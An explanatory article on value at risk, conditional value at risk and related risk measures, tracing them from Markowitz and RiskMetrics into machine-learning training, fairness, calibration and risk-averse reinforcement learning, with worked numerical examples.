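# Financial Risk Measures in AI: Conditional Value at Risk and the Limits of Tail Metrics

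## Risk measures in finance and the goals of learning systems

A risk measure turns a distribution of possible losses into one number. Banks use these numbers to set limits for traders and decide how much capital to hold against bad outcomes, and fund managers use them to compare investments. The best-known measures are value at risk (VaR), the loss at which the worst outcomes begin, and conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over those outcomes. Machine-learning researchers now use the same measures to train and test systems whose rare failures matter more than their typical behaviour, and some people propose them for AI governance. The measures have a mixed record in finance, where losses in several crashes far exceeded the reported figures.

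### Return against variance

The formal study of investment risk owes much to Markowitz (1952). In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz asked how an investor who already has beliefs about the available securities should divide money among them. He rejected one existing answer, maximising expected return, because it never favours diversification. An investor who follows that rule puts everything into the security with the highest expected return, which sensible investors do not do.

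In his alternative, expected return is desirable and variance is undesirable. Variance is the average squared deviation of the return from its mean. Let Xᵢ be the share of the money in security i, μᵢ its expected return, and σᵢⱼ the covariance of securities i and j, which is large when the two tend to rise and fall together. The portfolio then has

E = Σᵢ Xᵢμᵢ and V = Σᵢ Σⱼ XᵢXⱼσᵢⱼ

as its expected return and its variance. A portfolio is efficient if no other portfolio has less variance for at least the same expected return, or more expected return for at most the same variance. There are usually many efficient portfolios, and the investor picks one according to how much variance he or she will accept for a little more return.

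How much diversification reduces risk depends on the covariances between securities. Suppose two securities have the same variance v and a correlation of c, and an investor puts half the money in each. The portfolio's variance is v(1 + c)/2, which is half of v if the returns are uncorrelated (c = 0) and equal to v if they are perfectly correlated (c = 1). Markowitz gave the example of a portfolio of sixty railway securities, which is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in the same industry tend to do badly at the same time. He also argued that investors cannot remove all risk by holding more securities, because returns are too closely correlated.

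Variance has a drawback as a measure of risk because it counts gains as well as losses. An investment that earns 4 in 96% of cases and loses 96 in the other 4% resembles selling insurance. Its mirror image, which loses 4 in 96% of cases and gains 96 in the rest, resembles a lottery ticket. Both have an expected gain of zero and a variance of 384, so an investor who looks only at mean and variance has no reason to prefer either, although most people and regulators would see a considerable difference. Markowitz was aware of the issue. He noted that the asymmetry of a distribution may bear on a taste for gambling, and he recommended his rule to institutions that wish to avoid gambling. Decades later, on receiving the Nobel prize, he said that semivariance, which counts only adverse deviations, seemed a more plausible measure of risk.

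The 1952 article leaves open the large question of how investors should form their beliefs about future returns. Markowitz suggested using past returns as a provisional estimate, with corrections from experienced practitioners, and expected that someone would find better methods. All later work on risk measures likewise separates estimating the distribution from measuring its risk. The formula takes the distribution as its input, so if the distribution is wrong, the result will be wrong even if the formula is sound.

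### How value at risk became a standard

Banks wanted a figure for losses, in money, that they could add up across very different businesses. According to RiskMetrics Group's *Risk Management* (1999), a guide for practitioners, major US banks pioneered VaR in the 1980s as derivatives markets grew. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Two derivatives with the same face value can carry very different risks, so the older measures of exposure were of little use. A bank could calculate VaR for one position, a trading desk or the whole firm. J.P. Morgan's chairman had asked for a daily report on the firm's risks, so every afternoon staff recorded the bank's trading positions around the world and estimated the loss that the bank had only a 5% chance of exceeding over the next 24 hours.

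In October 1994 J.P. Morgan published its method under the name RiskMetrics. According to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), the release consisted of a fifty-page technical document and free data on volatilities and correlations in roughly twenty markets. There was little standardisation at the time, and the model soon became the benchmark. Euromoney's *Credit Risk* observed that the release had also been a superb way of marketing the Morgan name. By 1999 RiskMetrics Group was claiming that virtually all major financial institutions had made VaR a cornerstone of their daily risk measurement. The company sold risk software and had an interest in that claim, but the trade press also treated such models as accepted by regulators.

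The guide defines VaR as the "predicted worst-case loss" at a given confidence level, and this wording is unfortunate. In its example, a one-day VaR of $11 million at 95% confidence means that the firm should expect to lose more than $11 million on about one day in twenty, or roughly once a month. The loss on such a day might be $12 million or $500 million, and the VaR would be the same.

### Definitions

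Let L be the loss over some period, with a gain counting as a negative loss. Let α be the tail fraction, the share of worst outcomes under consideration, so that α = 0.05 means the worst 5%. (Finance often states this as a 95% confidence level.) Then

VaR_α(L) = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ α

CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(L) du

The first line gives the loss at which the tail begins. The second averages the loss levels from there to the most extreme. When α = 1, the tail contains every outcome and CVaR is the ordinary average loss. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible loss. CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same α. Banking rules use the name expected shortfall for CVaR, and have moved from VaR to this measure for market risk.

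Many texts describe CVaR more loosely, as the average loss given that the loss reaches VaR. This is correct when losses vary continuously, but can be wrong when losses are discrete. For example, a bond might lose 100 with a probability of 4% and otherwise lose nothing. At α = 0.05 its VaR is 0, because the chance of any loss is below 5%. Every outcome is a loss of at least 0, so the loose description averages over all outcomes and gives 4. The definition above averages over only the worst 5% of outcomes, which are the 4% in which the bond defaults and a further 1% in which it loses nothing. This gives (4 × 100 + 1 × 0)/5 = 80.

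The bond also illustrates the main complaint against VaR. If the loss on default were 10,000 instead of 100, VaR would still be 0, while CVaR would rise to 8,000. A trader whose only limit is a ceiling on VaR could therefore buy any amount of this bond.

### Coherence

What should one require of a risk measure? Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and gave the name "coherent" to any measure that has them all. For a risk measure ρ applied to losses, they are as follows:

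- Monotonicity: if one position loses at least as much as another in every circumstance, its risk is at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss c raises the risk by exactly c, and setting aside c in cash lowers it by c.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling a position doubles its risk, and likewise for any other positive multiple.
- Subadditivity: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂), so that combining two positions never produces more risk than the sum of their separate risks.

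Variance fails the first of these. A free lottery ticket can only gain, yet it has a higher variance than holding nothing. VaR satisfies the first three properties but fails the fourth. Suppose a second bond is identical to the first and defaults independently. The chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, and the chance that both default is only 0.16%. The pair therefore has a VaR of 100, although each bond alone has a VaR of 0. If two trading desks at a bank held one bond each, both would report no risk, even though the bank would have a VaR of 100.

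The worst 5% of outcomes for the pair consists of the 0.16% in which both bonds default and 4.84% in which only one does. The pair's CVaR is the average loss over these outcomes, (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100)/5 = 103.2, well below the 160 obtained by adding the two bonds' separate CVaRs.

| Measure (α = 0.05) | One bond | Sum of the separate figures | Both bonds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 4 | 8 | 8 |
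| Standard deviation (square root of variance) | 19.6 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

How much this matters depends on how the losses are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), VaR is subadditive at the usual tail fractions, and for a given average loss it ranks portfolios just as variance does. It can fail to be subadditive when losses are rare, large and lopsided. Not everyone agrees that a risk measure must be subadditive. When two firms merge, for instance, the failure of one part can bring down the other, whereas limited liability would have protected them as separate companies, so a merger can increase risk.

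Artzner and colleagues also showed that every coherent measure equals the highest expected loss across a set of alternative probability distributions over the same events. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α, which is 20 when α = 0.05. The bond's 4% chance of default can then rise to at most 80%, which gives an expected loss of 80, as before. CVaR can thus be read as a guard against probabilities that are wrong by up to a fixed factor. Because multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero, CVaR offers no protection against an event to which the original distribution gave zero probability.

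CVaR weights everything in the tail equally and ignores everything outside it. Spectral risk measures relax this:

ρ(L) = ∫₀¹ φ(u) VaR_u(L) du

Here φ is a set of weights that add up to one and never decrease as outcomes get worse. Equal weights give the average loss, and a weight of 1/α on the tail with zero elsewhere gives CVaR. A half-and-half mixture of the two is also spectral, and assigns the single bond a risk of 42. All spectral measures are coherent. VaR is not spectral, because it places all its weight on a single point and none on the worse outcomes beyond it.

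### What a learning system optimises

Training a machine-learning system also reduces many outcomes to one number, usually an average. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model's output is on one example. During training, a program computes the average loss over many examples and changes the parameters in small steps to reduce it. A model that is slightly wrong on every example can have the same average loss as one that is nearly perfect on most examples and disastrously wrong on a few.

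In reinforcement learning, a system acts over a series of steps, as when a program plays a game or steers a robot. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses each action. The episode return, G, is the sum of the rewards its actions earn in one run, unlike a financial return, which is the gain on an investment. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected episode return, which is essentially the rule that Markowitz rejected for investors. To apply a risk measure, one sets the loss L = −G, so that a low return counts as a high loss.

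The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose policy A has a return of 10 in 99% of runs and −500 in the remaining 1%, while policy B always has a return of 4. A has the higher average return, 4.9 against 4. A also ranks higher under VaR at α = 0.05, because returns of −500 occur in fewer than 5% of runs. CVaR at the same α, measured as a loss, is 92 for A and −4 for B, so B ranks higher. Whether B is the better choice depends on what a return of −500 stands for, since in a video game it may not matter.

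A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is also a policy. Its actions are the words or word fragments it adds to a text one at a time. Good answers have no natural score, so developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. Usually, if the reward model scores answers a and b as r(a) and r(b), the predicted probability that a person prefers a is 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on average, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward model replaces human judgement in this last stage, and its scores can be wrong.

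### Where a risk measure can enter

The most direct way to use a risk measure in a learning system is to put it in the training objective. Instead of the average loss, developers can minimise CVaR, or a mixture such as (1 − λ) × average + λ × CVaR, where λ sets the balance between average and tail performance. A formula published in 2000 makes CVaR practical to minimise. Developers can also keep the average as the objective and use the risk measure as a constraint, choosing the policy with the highest expected return among those whose CVaR for some harm, such as damage from collisions, stays below a limit. This resembles the investor's problem of maximising return for a given variance.

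Evaluators can also use a risk measure to test a system after training. They run the system many times, score each run and average the worst fraction α of the scores. The test does not change the system, so anyone with access can do it, including an outside auditor. An organisation might then consider the result when deciding whether to deploy, for example by refusing to release a system whose CVaR exceeds a threshold, much as a bank sets limits for a trading desk.

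In all of these uses, somebody has to define the loss L and decide what it varies over. A bank's trading loss is an amount of money, and market prices supply a daily record of it. The loss for a language model may be a score from a reward model, and the worst 5% could mean the worst prompts, the worst of many answers to one prompt, or the answers as judged by the least satisfied users. A system can do well on one of these tails and badly on another. Distribution shift further complicates the decision to deploy, because people use a system in conditions that differ from those in which its developers trained and tested it. A CVaR from the test therefore describes the tail under test conditions, not necessarily the tail in use.

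## Training a model on its worst losses

CVaR training is simplest in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, such as photographs labeled with the objects they show. Each example produces one loss, and together these losses form the distribution. CVaR training lowers the average of the largest losses, rather than the average of all of them as ordinary training does.

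Suppose a model has the following losses on ten examples:

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 10, 20

The ten losses average 4. At α = 0.2 the tail consists of the two worst examples, so CVaR is (10 + 20)/2 = 15. VaR is 3, because exactly 20% of the losses are greater than 3. A second model with a loss of 5 on every example has a higher average loss (5 instead of 4) but a much lower CVaR (5 instead of 15).

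### What makes CVaR attractive, and what it costs

The main argument for CVaR, as the comparison above shows, is that many good results cannot offset a terrible one, as they can in an average. However, the second model does worse than the first on eight of the ten examples, so a developer who chooses it accepts poorer results in most cases in return for avoiding the two large losses.

Developers can set α to choose any point between the average loss and the single largest loss. The mathematics doesn't determine the right value, and the choice can change which model ranks better. In the example, the second model has the lower CVaR when α is below 0.8 and the higher CVaR when α is above it. A small α also leaves fewer examples to learn from. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit on how far CVaR in the training data can differ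 from CVaR in the population it was drawn from. The limit is proportional to 1/(α√N), where N is the number of examples, so a developer who divides α by ten needs a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee.

CVaR is also coherent, and it is convex in the loss, meaning that the CVaR of a blend of two sets of losses is never higher than the same blend of their CVaRs. If the loss on each example is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the model's parameters, then so is CVaR, and any low point is the lowest. VaR can have many separate low points, which makes it hard to minimise. Neural networks lose most of the benefit of CVaR's convexity because their losses are already non-convex in their parameters.

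Finally, boards and regulators already know CVaR from banking, where it is called expected shortfall. A developer can say "the average loss in the worst 5% of cases" and expect a risk committee to understand. This familiarity can mislead, however, because an image classifier has no equivalent of the capital with which a bank can compare its expected shortfall. The worst 5% of a set of test photographs also has little in common with the worst 5% of trading days.

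### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definition of CVaR is awkward to use in training. One must know VaR to tell which examples belong to the tail, and VaR changes whenever the model does. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, removed the difficulty with a formula that appeared in a journal the following year:

CVaR_α(L) = min over η of { η + E[max(L − η, 0)]/α }

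Here η (eta) is a trial threshold, E is the average, and max(L − η, 0) is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not.

To see why the formula works, raise η by a tiny amount δ. The first term grows by δ. Every loss above η now exceeds it by δ less, so the second term shrinks by δ × P(L > η)/α. The total therefore changes by

δ × (1 − P(L > η)/α)

This slope is negative while the share of losses above η is greater than α, and positive once the share is less than α. The minimum is at the smallest η where the share is α or less, which is VaR.

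The formula's minimum value, reached at VaR, is CVaR. If exactly a fraction α of the losses exceed VaR, the second term is the average amount by which they exceed it, and adding VaR gives their average size. If fewer than α exceed VaR, the rest of the tail lies exactly at VaR and has no excess, so the formula still holds. For the bond in the previous section, which loses 100 with a probability of 4%, VaR at α = 0.05 is 0 and the formula gives 0 + 4/0.05 = 80, as before. Rockafellar and Uryasev at first assumed that losses vary continuously, then extended the theory to discrete losses, such as the ten above, in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002).

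The table applies the formula to the ten losses at α = 0.2.

| Threshold η | Average excess over η | Average excess ÷ 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |

The total has its minimum of 15 at every threshold from 3 to 10, because no loss lies between those values. VaR is the lowest threshold that gives the minimum.

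In practice, a program adjusts η and the model's parameters together and reaches a low CVaR without first calculating VaR. For an investment portfolio, whose loss is a weighted sum, the problem reduces to linear programming, a standard type of calculation that computers can do with very many variables.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also found that minimising CVaR, VaR or variance leads to the same portfolio if losses follow a normal distribution and the investor's minimum return is a binding requirement. They used this fact to test their method on a mixture of large-company shares, small-company shares and government bonds, comparing its answer with that of Markowitz's older approach. CVaR leads to different decisions only when the losses are lopsided or have unusually heavy tails.

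### Learning from a few examples at a time

Each small step of training goes against the gradient, which is the direction in the space of parameters along which the loss rises fastest. With N examples and losses L₁ to L_N, the quantity to reduce is

η + (1/(αN)) Σᵢ max(Lᵢ − η, 0)

An example whose loss is below η contributes zero, and a small change to the parameters leaves it at zero, so only the worst fraction α of the examples affects the gradient. Among the ten losses above, the examples with losses of 10 and 20 each have a weight of one half, instead of the one tenth they would have in ordinary training. The other eight have no weight, but they can regain it later. If training lowers the loss of 10 to 2, the example with a loss of 3 takes its place in the tail.

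Large datasets make this harder, because programs usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Curi and colleagues pointed out that only about a fraction α of such a batch carries any information, and the formula multiplies the gradients of those examples by 1/α. With α = 0.01 and batches of 100, a batch contains one useful example on average, and more than a third of batches contain none. Each useful example's gradient is multiplied by 100, so the estimates vary widely from step to step. According to *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025), this variance typically grows as the tail gets smaller, so methods that control it by drawing more samples need much more computation.

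A simple alternative is to train on the worst fraction α of each batch, but this underestimates the tail because many batches miss the worst examples. For example, the largest of five losses drawn at random with replacement from the list of ten averages about 11.6 instead of 15. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) showed in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the underestimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(αn) for batches of n examples. In their experiments, its effect on the final model was already small for most batches larger than ten. They also found that the number of gradient calculations needs to grow only in proportion to 1/α, whereas the earlier guarantee for a method of this kind grew with 1/α². For convex losses, they proved that no method can improve much on 1/α in the worst case.

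### Guarding against a different mix of cases

CVaR training has a second interpretation, which explains much of its appeal for safety. The previous section mentioned that CVaR equals the highest expected loss over all distributions that multiply the original probabilities by at most 1/α. In a dataset of N examples, each example ordinarily has a weight of 1/N. Let q₁ to q_N be a different set of weights. Then

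CVaR_α = max Σᵢ qᵢLᵢ, where 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/(αN) and Σᵢ qᵢ = 1

The weighted average is largest when the example with the highest loss gets as much weight as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the weights add up to one. The result is the average of the worst fraction α of the losses, which is CVaR. For the ten losses at α = 0.2, the cap is one half, so the losses of 20 and 10 each get half the weight and the average is again 15.

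Minimising CVaR is therefore the same as minimising the expected loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a fixed limit. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, in which one chooses a set of possible distributions and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them. The approach has a longer history in operations research than in machine learning, and the survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) already lists this set of weights as the one corresponding to CVaR.

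The equivalence guarantees a limit on the model's average loss when the mix of data changes within a set range. Suppose that 10% of the photographs in a dataset show night scenes. At α = 0.2, weights can rise up to fivefold, so night scenes could make up as much as half of the reweighted data. If the model's CVaR on the original data is 15, its average loss is at most 15 under any reweighting within that fivefold limit. Nobody has to identify the night scenes in advance, because the same guarantee covers snowy scenes, blurred scenes and any other subset.

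The guarantee covers changes in the proportions of cases already in the data. Absent cases keep a weight of zero, so if the photographs include no fog, a low CVaR does not show how well the model handles fog. The guarantee also fails if a rare case becomes common enough to exceed the cap, as when night scenes go from 1% of the data to 20% and α is 0.2. Finally, it assumes that the losses themselves stay the same, but they will change if a new camera produces darker images than any in the training data.

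But within its range, the guarantee may be stricter than anyone needs. The worst mix puts all its weight on the examples with the highest losses, which may have nothing in common. Some may be mistakes. If somebody has labelled a photograph of a cat as a dog, a good model will have a high loss on it, and CVaR training will push the model towards the wrong answer. Curi and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case distribution might be too pessimistic to occur in practice.

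### Support vector machines and fairness

Machine-learning researchers were minimising CVaR before most of them used the name. A support vector machine is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and it works by drawing a boundary between two categories with as wide a margin as possible. In 2000, the year in which the CVaR formula appeared in print, Schölkopf and colleagues introduced a version with a setting called ν (nu). Apart from a term that keeps the parameters small, it minimises

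−νρ + (1/N) Σᵢ max(ρ − mᵢ, 0)

where ρ is the width of the margin and mᵢ measures how far example i lies on the correct side of the boundary. Dividing by ν and writing η = −ρ and Lᵢ = −mᵢ turns this into the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression with α = ν. Takeda and Sugiyama drew the connection in 2008, and Curi and colleagues cite a later account of it by Gotoh and Takeda. The link helps to explain a well-known feature of these machines, which is that the boundary depends only on the examples closest to it or on the wrong side. Those examples are the tail. Other researchers later proposed training on the average of the k largest losses, which is CVaR with α = k/N, without mentioning the measure.

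Work on fairness borrowed openly from the financial literature. A classifier can have a low average loss and still perform badly for one group of people, particularly if the group is small. In *Fairness Risk Measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) proposed that a fair classifier should have similar average losses across groups, and showed how risk measures can express this requirement. Minimising CVaR is one special case of their approach. Their definition handles many groups, and even continuous characteristics, while remaining convex, whereas several earlier definitions allowed only two groups or led to non-convex problems.

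Suppose four groups of equal size have average losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Raising the first three to 5 would make the groups equal but help nobody. CVaR never falls when losses rise, so it does not reward this change, but at α = 0.25 it does not penalise it either, because the CVaR is 5 in both cases. Adding the ordinary average to the objective would penalise it. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) includes a mixture of this kind, which combines the average of several separate risks with their CVaR. *Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) measures the risk for each group within a category, combines the groups with a measure that penalises unusually high risks, and then combines the categories.

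These methods require data on group membership, which developers often lack or may not be allowed to use. CVaR over individual examples offers a partial substitute. According to the survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), controlling the upper tail of losses across individuals can make performance more consistent even when their sensitive characteristics are unknown. By the reweighting argument, CVaR at α = 0.1 is an upper limit on the average loss of every group that makes up at least 10% of the data, even if no one has identified that group.

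Protecting smaller groups this way requires a smaller α, and when α is too small the protection becomes useless. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) applies an earlier proof to a CVaR-type objective and concludes that when the worst group is small enough, the best solution can be a uniform classifier, which gives every category the same probability.

### When a useless model has the better CVaR

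A uniform classifier can have a lower CVaR than an accurate one. Many classifiers train on the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose a model chooses between two categories, always with 95% confidence, and is right 95% of the time. Its loss is 0.05 when it is right and 3.00 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.20. A uniform model, which always gives both categories a probability of one half, has a loss of 0.69 on every example. At α = 0.05, CVaR is 3.00 for the accurate model and 0.69 for the uniform model. The accurate model has the lower CVaR only if α is above about 0.23.

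Curi and colleagues compared ordinary training with direct minimisation of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula on eight public classification datasets, using an α of 0.01. Direct minimisation produced a low CVaR of the log loss but poor accuracy, because the model assigned nearly equal probabilities to all classes. The same happened with a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

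Their own method starts by drawing examples uniformly, then gradually raises the chance of drawing those with high losses, up to the cap that α sets. Each gradient keeps its normal size, so training stays stable. On three image datasets, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary training and had a lower CVaR. In one comparison, it reached 85% training accuracy after 7 passes through the data, against 9 for ordinary training, while direct minimisation never got above 70%. Direct minimisation therefore fails partly because of how the program minimises CVaR, and not only because of CVaR itself.

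The researchers also tested whether their method protects against a change in the mix of cases. They removed training examples so that the common category became the rare one, at 10% of the training data, and left the test data unchanged. With α = 0.1, their method had the highest test accuracy. It also did best on CIFAR-10 when they made some categories much rarer than others in training, though the advantage was clear for one type of neural network and slight for another. The likely reason, according to the authors, is that a network that fits its training data perfectly has a loss of zero on every example, so its average loss and its CVaR are both zero and there is no tail left to improve. This limits what CVaR can add for very large models that can memorise their training data. The tests also changed only the proportions of familiar categories, which is the one kind of change that the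 theory covers.

Levy and colleagues measured the exchange between average and worst-case performance more directly. They used CVaR and two related objectives to train the final layer of image classifiers, leaving the rest of each network fixed. In one experiment the data consisted of 60,000 handwritten digits and only 600 typed ones. The loss on the worst group fell by between 17.5% and 27% compared with ordinary training, with little or no harm to average performance, although accuracy on that group improved only slightly. The second experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories:

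| Change from ordinary training on ImageNet | Ten worst categories | All categories |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 5–10% lower | up to 10% higher |
| Accuracy | about 4 points higher | about 1 point lower |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful a mistake is in each category. The researchers also tuned their settings to improve results on the hardest groups, so a developer who does not know which groups to check may gain less. The researchers expected larger benefits where the data contain distinct groups and where a model's probabilities matter as well as its choice of answer.

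### Calibration inside and outside the tail

People who act on a model's probabilities need them to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk of a disease have it. But a model could be perfectly calibrated by giving every patient the overall rate of the disease. A useful model also separates patients who have the disease from those who do not, which statisticians call refinement. For common loss functions, the average loss is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error.

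Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, a workshop paper, examined what happens to these errors when a developer minimises CVaR instead. Their analysis starts from a relation that, for continuous losses, one can write as

CVaR = average loss + (1 − α) × (average loss in the tail − average loss outside it)

The ten losses also satisfy it. The eight outside the tail average 1.25, and 4 + 0.8 × (15 − 1.25) = 15. Verma and colleagues split each of the three averages into calibration and refinement errors, which have a plus sign in the tail and a minus sign outside it. They conclude that CVaR improves calibration and refinement in the tail but worsens them outside it.

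Despite the minus sign, minimising CVaR neither rewards nor penalises poor predictions in ordinary cases. The first term, the average loss, includes the losses outside the tail with a weight of 1 − α, and the subtraction cancels them exactly. Training will therefore make a change that helps the tail even if it harms everything else. How often such conflicts arise depends on the model and the data.

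The conflict did not appear in the overall figures from the paper's simulation. The simulation used 5,000 artificial patients, a fifth of whom had a rare, evolving disease, and compared a simple model fitted by ordinary training with one fitted by minimising CVaR. The figures below are expected calibration errors, which measure the typical gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency.

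| Calibration error | Ordinary training | CVaR training |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 6.44% | 3.67% |
| Patients with the disease | 21.08% | 7.53% |

CVaR training improved calibration for patients with the disease and for patients overall. The model from ordinary training looked helpful across the whole population, but for patients with the disease it would have led to harmful decisions at many of the risk thresholds a doctor might use. CVaR training removed that harm. But the simulation is a mild test because, under the paper's definition, the tail was the worst 70% of cases, so most of the data still counted.

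Verma and colleagues also suggest that average calibration and refinement can only improve under CVaR. Levy and colleagues' ImageNet results count against this as a general rule, since average log loss, which includes both kinds of error, rose by up to 10%. For a system with one critical task, such as screening for a dangerous disease, worse predictions elsewhere may be acceptable. Verma and colleagues are more doubtful about general-purpose language models, whose users also depend on them for ordinary requests. They suggest limiting tail-sensitive training to fine-tuning for specific safety-critical applications.

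## Risk-averse decisions over many steps

A robot or a trading program acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situations it meets later. Its losses add up over a run, so a designer who wants it to avoid risk must decide when to apply the risk measure. The designer can apply it once to the total loss, or at every step to the losses that may still follow. Both methods give the same result for the ordinary average, but they can give very different results for CVaR.

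### Exponential utility

Risk-averse methods for repeated decisions are much older than CVaR. Howard and Matheson (1972) studied Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the action taken there. Instead of the average total reward, they maximised the average of an exponential utility function, under which each extra unit of reward adds less than the one before. In terms of losses, this is the same as minimising the entropic risk measure

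ρ_β(L) = (1/β) ln E[e^(βL)]

where β is a positive number that sets the degree of risk aversion. As β approaches zero, the measure approaches the average loss, and as β grows, it approaches the worst possible loss. For small β it is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, which resembles Markowitz's trade-off.

The entropic risk measure suits repeated decisions because e^(β(L₁ + L₂)) equals e^(βL₁) × e^(βL₂). Losses that have already happened become a constant factor, which doesn't affect which action is best from now on. A program can therefore start at the last step and work backwards. Suppose a system enters a hazardous state with a probability of 0.2, and in this state it loses 100 with a probability of 0.2. In all other cases it loses nothing. With β = 0.01, the risk in the hazardous state is 29.5. Treating arrival in that state as a certain loss of 29.5 and applying the measure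 again at the start gives 6.6. Over the whole run the system has a 4% chance of losing 100, and applying the measure directly to that distribution also gives 6.6.

β is harder to interpret than a tail fraction, and its right value changes if losses are in cents instead of dollars. The measure is also not coherent, because doubling a position can more than double its risk. If the possible loss in the example rises from 100 to 200, the risk rises from 6.6 to 22.8.

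### CVaR of the whole run and CVaR at each step

In the same case, CVaR with α = 0.2 is the average loss over the worst 20% of runs. These are the 4% in which the system loses 100 and a further 16% in which it loses nothing, so the CVaR of the whole run is 0.04 × 100/0.2 = 20.

The step-by-step calculation starts in the hazardous state, where the chance of losing 100 is 20%. The worst 20% of outcomes are therefore all losses of 100, and CVaR is 100. At the start of the run, the system has a 20% chance of entering that state, which now counts as a loss of 100, so CVaR is again 100. A 4% chance of losing 100 thus gets the same CVaR as a certain loss of 100. Researchers call the whole-run version static and the step-by-step version nested or dynamic.

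The gap comes from CVaR's reweighting, which at α = 0.2 can raise probabilities up to fivefold. The whole-run version applies this once, raising the 4% chance to 20%, while the step-by-step version applies it at both steps, raising the chance to 100% (5 × 5 × 4%). With α = 0.05 and ten steps, the combined multiplier can reach 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, so the step-by-step figure tends towards the worst case over long episodes. In the example, a system that minimised the step-by-step figure would accept a certain loss of 99 at the outset to avoid a 4% chance of losing 100.

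Whole-run CVaR has a different problem when the system can reconsider its plan. Suppose that in the hazardous state it can pay 30 to avoid the gamble. At the start, a plan to gamble has a CVaR of 20. A plan to pay has a CVaR of 30, because the worst 20% of runs are those in which the system enters the hazardous state and pays, so gambling is the better plan. But if the system recalculates CVaR when it reaches the hazardous state, gambling has a CVaR of 100 and paying has a CVaR of 30, so paying now looks better than the original plan.

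A designer who cares about the worst 20% of runs should want the system to follow the original plan and gamble, because this lowers the average loss in those runs from 30 to 20. Applying α = 0.2 again in the hazardous state is a mistake, because every run that reaches that state already belongs to the original tail. The correct comparison there is between average losses.

Step-by-step risk can still be easier to compute. *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives conditions under which the risk of a long sequence of losses has a recursive form, so a program can combine one-step risk measures instead of examining every possible run. But the result may not describe the tail of total losses. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, note that step-by-step policies tend to be harder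 to interpret and are often too conservative. Whole-run CVaR is closer to what people usually mean by the risk of a run, and most of the methods below target it.

### The CVaR policy gradient

The CVaR training in the previous section assumed that changing the model leaves the data unchanged. A policy, by contrast, partly determines which situations arise, so changing it alters the distribution of outcomes as well as the loss in each one. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a gradient for this case. Their algorithm repeats the following steps:

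1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record each episode return.
2. Sort the returns and find the α-quantile q, the return at which the worst fraction α begins.
3. Discard every episode with a return above q.
4. Adjust the policy's parameters using the remaining episodes, each weighted by the difference between its return and q.

With Gᵢ as the return of episode i, the adjustment goes in the direction

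(1/(αN)) Σ (Gᵢ − q) ∇ log pᵢ

The sum covers only the episodes with Gᵢ ≤ q. Here pᵢ is the product of the probabilities the policy gave to the actions in episode i, and ∇ log pᵢ is the direction to change the parameters to make those actions more likely. The environment's probabilities do not appear in the sum, so computing it does not require knowing how the environment works.

With 100 episodes and α = 0.05, the algorithm uses the five episodes with the lowest returns and discards the other 95. Suppose those five returns are −40, −25, −12, −10 and −8. The fifth sets the threshold q at −8, and subtracting q from each return gives differences of −32, −17, −4, −2 and 0. The fifth episode therefore has no weight. The other four have negative weights, so the update makes their actions less likely, most strongly those of the worst episode. No episode ever has a positive weight, so good actions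 become more likely only because bad ones become less likely.

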